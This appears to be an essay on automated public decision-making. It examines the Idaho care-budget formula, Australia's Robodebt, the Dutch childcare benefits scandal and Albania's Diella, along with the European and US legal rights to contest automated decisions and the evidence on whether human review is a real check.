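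Care budgets in Idaho fell by as much as 42% when the state introduced a new formula around 2011. The state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret, until a lawsuit forced it to. Idaho had started with 3,512 people's records but could use only 733. Smuha (2024), in *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law*, quotes an analysis showing that the formula took $5,715 off some budgets because a person needed help with feeding, an error a human assessor would have noticed. When certain needs usually occur together, a statistical model can struggle to tell which of them raises the cost, and may give one of them a negative amount.

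The state's staff estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of participants (360 to 540 people) too little, but the state had never checked who they were. It had once allowed a person to reconsider the software's figure, and 62% of the budgets reconsidered this way increased. People with obvious errors were probably more likely to ask for a review, so the share would have been lower if every budget had been reviewed. The state nonetheless abolished the process. Afterwards, managers could raise a budget only to protect "health and safety", a standard nobody had defined, and hearing officers could not raise one at all.

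The court held in 2016 that the tool was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily. It ordered the state to work with the plaintiffs' lawyers to improve the tool and test it regularly, but did not ban it. An earlier injunction had restored an estimated $16 million in assistance, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults* (2014). But *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the group's page on the case, reports that in 2024, twelve years after the lawsuit began, the court appointed a special master to speed things up.

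### Debts in Australia

Between July 2015 and November 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, Australia's welfare agency compared people's reported earnings with tax records and demanded money from those it thought it had overpaid. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records contained only the total each employer had paid them over a longer period. Unless the person supplied other evidence that the agency accepted, the software spread that total evenly across the period.

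Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no income while claiming. If her employer's tax record covers the whole year, the software divides her A$26,000 by 26 and calculates that she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 when she had no work. She then receives a demand to repay benefits she was entitled to.

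Jenkins (2021), in *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds*, reports that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, according to ZDNet's *Federal Court approves AU$112m compensation in settlement for robo-debt failure*.

Many people contested these debts and won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous decisions while the scheme continued. Each decision settled only one person's debt, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so officials could lose a case and keep using the same method on everyone else. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, as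 Deanna Amato's test case was reaching the Federal Court. It later conceded that the debts had no proper legal basis, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement for the failures*.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found in 2023 that the agency's use of averaging neither gave accurate results nor complied with the law. In June 2026, the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* dealt with setting aside and replacing the original settlement, after the Commission had brought new evidence to light. The court's summary headings describe the scheme as a "fiasco in public administration".

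Averaging was a mistake that predated the automation. The Commission's report, in a passage reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, says it had been used in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement. But officials had also been able to check the results. The Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* explains that an officer who found a discrepancy would ask the employer when the person had earned the money, until the new system removed this step in 2016. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the agency had reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, whereas the unlawful debts affected an average of about 100,000 people a year.

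The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about the government, was partly reassured at first. About 20% of the people the agency contacted turned out to owe nothing, roughly the same share as under the manual process. That comparison was accurate but gave little information about the other 80%, many of whom had a debt only because they had not found old payslips.

### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

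After a fraud scandal in 2013, the Dutch tax authority became much stricter about childcare benefits. It paid parents an advance with few checks and verified their claims later. The law said that a parent owed "the entire amount of the recovery". Smuha explains that officials took this to mean that a parent who could not prove some of her hours or her own contribution had to repay the whole year's benefit, even if she had acted in good faith. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not document €200 of her contribution could owe the full €10,000.

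Officials used software to help choose whom to investigate. A model trained on past cases gave each application a risk score, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials then examined the highest-scoring applications. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. But officials also made harsh decisions without the model. A 2017 report by the national ombudsman described 232 families who lost their benefits because officials suspected the childminding agency they used.

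Many parents appealed and lost, because the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. The ombudsman, journalists, a lawyer and a few members of parliament kept public attention on the affair. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 blamed legislators and judges as well as the tax authority, and the government resigned a month later. By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, including some whom the model had not selected.

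### How much of this was automation's fault

One way to separate the faults is to imagine careful clerks applying the same rules by hand. In Australia and the Netherlands, the clerks would still have demanded money that people did not owe, or far more than was fair. In Idaho, a clerk would probably have questioned a formula that cut someone's budget because they needed help to eat.

| Case | Main fault | What people did without the software | What automation added |
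|---|---|---|---|
| England | Using a school's record to grade individual pupils | Teachers gave generous grades | The same method in every school on one day |
| Arkansas | Poor notice, a coding error, sudden cuts | Nurses may have been inconsistent | Fixed hours that staff could not adjust |
| Idaho | Bad data and a faulty formula | Reviewers raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered | Errors that participants could not see |
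| Australia | An unlawful way to calculate income | Staff sometimes averaged income too | Far more debts and fewer checks |
| Netherlands | An all-or-nothing rule and discrimination | Officials targeted families on weak suspicion | Biased selection of whom to investigate |

Automation can also make mistakes easier to correct. Once the Idaho lawsuit exposed the negative amount for help with feeding, programmers could correct it for every participant at once, whereas changing the habits of a hundred nurses would take longer. But participants first had to go to court to see the formula. And a formula that is easy to correct doesn't help if the government wants the wrong result, as Australia's did when it counted on recovering the debts to improve its budget.

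These cases don't show how often automated decisions fail. Scholars study scandals because they leave good records, and Smuha acknowledges that she chose examples that threaten the rule of law. A fairer sample would include the kidney rules and Boston's bus routes. Still, the failures show what people need when a system goes wrong, and lawmakers have since made some of those needs legal rights.

### What the law requires in Europe

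Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when a contract requires such a decision, when the person explicitly consents, or when a law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards. A legislature can therefore let software decide who gets a benefit, much as Congress authorised the matching of kidneys, if it protects the people affected.

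The word "solely" once seemed to let an organisation avoid the rule by having a person sign off on every result and saying that the software had decided nothing. In 2020, Ofqual told the British data protection regulator that its grading model involved no automated decisions, because teachers and exam boards took part. The EU's Court of Justice made this argument harder to use in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. The agency said that the bank had made the decision, but the court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it.

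In February 2025 the same court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court said she was entitled to know the procedure and principles that had produced her result, in a form she could understand. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different information about her would have changed the result might be. If the company claimed that this would reveal a trade secret, a court or regulator had to see the information and decide what to disclose. Under this ruling, Idaho could not have kept its formula from everyone just by calling it a secret.

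Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people affected by decisions that a high-risk AI system helped to make, such as decisions about eligibility for public benefits or students' marks. They can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The Act also requires good data, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 delayed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Lawyers may disagree about whether anyone can use the right to an explanation before December 2027, because it is in a different chapter from the delayed duties but covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

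The AI Act would also not cover some of the worst cases. Robodebt divided a sum of money by a number of fortnights, a calculation too simple to count as artificial intelligence. Article 22 of the GDPR is broader in this respect because it covers any automated decision, however simple the software.

Britain kept the GDPR's rules when it left the EU but loosened them in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations have been able to make significant decisions by software alone in most cases, unless the decisions use sensitive information such as health or ethnicity. They must still tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, challenge it and ask for a human to intervene. The Act counts a decision as automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it. Britain has moved from generally forbidding automated decisions to allowing them and relying on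 people to object, which will work best for those who know their rights and have time to use them.

All these rights belong to individuals, which Alnemr identified as a gap in the EU's data protection law. They would have helped an English pupil more than a Boston parent, because the Boston timetable was not a decision about any one parent.

### What the law requires in the United States

The United States has no general law like Article 22, so people rely mainly on the constitutional right to due process. The Idaho court applied that right by weighing what participants stood to lose, how likely errors were, how much better procedures would help, and what those procedures would cost the state. It concluded that Idaho must give its reasons for rejecting a challenge, define "health and safety" in writing, and let people use the assessor's scoring booklet at a hearing, even though a publisher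 held the copyright.

The court also required the state to ensure that everyone who appealed had a competent person to help. Almost 39% of the participants had no legal guardian, and one person who helped them said that most of her clients couldn't read their budget notice. The requirement goes further to protect the right to contest than most laws on AI do, because a clear explanation and a fair hearing are of little use to someone who cannot fill in the form to request them.

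*Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues that in all but trivial or routine cases, people should be able to present their side, receive a judgment from a human, hear the reasons for it, and appeal. It concedes that no highest court has yet decided whether the judge must be human. In its example, a state offers disabled people an extra $20 a month if they let software monitor their social media for signs that they can work. If the software decides that they can, their benefits end and they cannot appeal. Some libertarians would accept this as a free exchange. The chapter holds that nobody should be able to sell these rights, even if allowing such sales would make people better off overall.

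Another reason to prevent such a deal is that one person's appeal may expose a mistake that affects thousands of others. If most participants in Idaho had taken $20 a month to give up their appeals, people might never have learned that the software penalised some participants for needing more help. The deal could have been sensible for each person and still made the system harder to correct.

Similar disputes are still reaching the courts. The National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State* describes a challenge to an algorithm that reduces home care in Nebraska.

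Some scholars think better procedures miss the main issue. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, argue that a government needs authorisation from the people it governs before it uses such systems, and that local bodies such as tenant councils should be able to refuse them. This would cover collective decisions, where individual rights leave a gap. But giving each local body a veto could make it hard to run a national benefit that treats people alike.

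### When human review is a real check

British and European law both depend heavily on human involvement, so it matters whether reviewers correct mistakes. The evidence that they do is mixed. Danaher feared that reviewers could do little about reasoning they did not understand.

In Michigan, a system called MIDAS accused more than 40,000 people of defrauding the state's unemployment insurance. The state later reviewed 22,427 accusations the software had made by itself and found 93% of them wrong. Of about 31,000 accusations made with some human involvement, 44% were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much people helped. But a process that gets 44% of its fraud accusations wrong is unacceptable, even with human involvement.

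Evidence from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more encouraging. A technical fault made the hotline's software show call workers some incorrect risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. They may have done better than reviewers elsewhere because they had other information about the family and were allowed to disagree with the score.

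Reviewers can also reject an algorithm's advice in the wrong cases. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. In one, 904 members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person they were judging, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. The researchers did not find this pattern among 1,345 civil servants, but these officials were surveyed soon after the childcare benefits scandal and may have been unusually alert to stereotyping.

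In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that their supposed oversight makes faulty systems look safe. He would require agencies to show, before adopting a system, that it is suitable and that the proposed oversight works.

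The Idaho case shows why reviewers may fail even when they mean well. A lawyer for the participants, quoted in a University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation article, said that officials who heard appeals would say they lacked the authority and expertise to question the formula's result. Idaho's earlier reviewers could change a budget, and they often did. In the Dutch case, officials who examined high-risk applications were not told why the model had selected those applications, so a high score could make an innocent gap in the paperwork look suspicious.

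A reviewer therefore needs the power to change the result, information that the software did not use, enough time, and no reason to fear disagreeing. Even then, the share of decisions that reviewers overturn is a poor test of their work. If 20 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, a perfect reviewer overturns 2%, but so does a careless one who changes 20 correct decisions and misses every mistake.

An agency could test its reviewers more directly by mixing 100 files with known errors into their ordinary work. If they catch 90, the review is probably a real check. If they catch only five, it is a formality, and a court should treat the decisions as automated, whatever the agency calls them. The test files would have to look like any others, and an outside body should choose the errors, because the agency could easily pick obvious ones.

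### Albania's software minister

Two governments have recently announced plans to hand much more decision-making to automated systems. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named Diella, a digital assistant, as a minister and said it would gradually take over the awarding of government contracts to rid the process of corruption. Diella had previously helped people get documents from a government website.

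Diella's title suggests more power than the law gave it. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the software, and did not appoint it to office. Opposition politicians still called the arrangement unconstitutional. TRT World reports that the government has formally given Diella the task of managing procurement, but describes it as "a supervised workflow tool". If that description is right, officials still award the contracts and must answer for them, and Diella belongs at the lowest degree of automation, as Boston's timetable software did.

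Procurement is a reasonable place to try automation. Software cannot take a bribe, and the losing bidders are companies with lawyers, who can challenge a decision much more easily than a disabled person in Idaho. But officials still write the requirements for each contract, and a corrupt one can write them so that only one company qualifies. In December 2025 prosecutors had the director and deputy director of the agency that built Diella placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The allegations concerned the officials, not Diella's results, but they show why software can't prevent corruption in procurement if the officials who control its inputs are corrupt.

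### The United Arab Emirates' plan

In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced that it would run half of its government services on AI agents within two years. In a commentary, Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister, call the plan reckless. They quote its description of AI as an "executive partner" that "analyzes, decides, executes, and improves in real time", and say it would do this without human intervention. They also say that the government will judge ministries partly by how fast they adopt AI, and warn that people could be sent from one automated system to another with no person to talk to.

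Their warning is plausible, but "half of government services" could include anything from renewing a driving licence to stopping a widow's pension. The plan would be fairly modest if the agents mainly handled renewals, and unprecedented if they also refused benefits and residence permits. A target based on the number of services gives ministries a reason to start with the simple ones, while a reward for speed gives them a reason not to spend time on appeals.

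People in the UAE would have few ways to stop a bad system. No elected legislature can repeal such a plan, because the Federal National Council is only half elected and mainly advises. The 2021 data protection law lets people object to automated decisions, but it doesn't apply to government bodies. Many residents are foreign workers, who may hesitate to challenge the state that issues their visas. In Pettit's terms, people in the UAE would lack contestation and equal influence, and a well-behaved agent would not give them either. But automation would not have taken these away, because people already lack both when officials make the decisions.

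A government could reduce the danger by letting software approve applications and leaving refusals to people. Most applicants would get their answer at once, and nobody would lose anything because of software alone. But this works only if approvals are final. The Dutch tax authority paid parents quickly with few checks, then demanded the money back years later, when the parents had spent it and lost the receipts.

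Proper appeals would also cost less than officials might fear. Suppose agents make a million decisions a year and 1% of them are wrong. If only the 10,000 people with wrong decisions appeal, and each appeal takes four hours, the state needs about 24 full-time reviewers to cover the 40,000 hours. If 5% of the people with correct decisions appeal as well, it needs about 140. Idaho's hearings alone took two to four hours, and preparing for them took many more, so the state might need several times as many reviewers. It would also have to find the people who don't appeal because they don't know a decision was wrong or can't manage the process without help.
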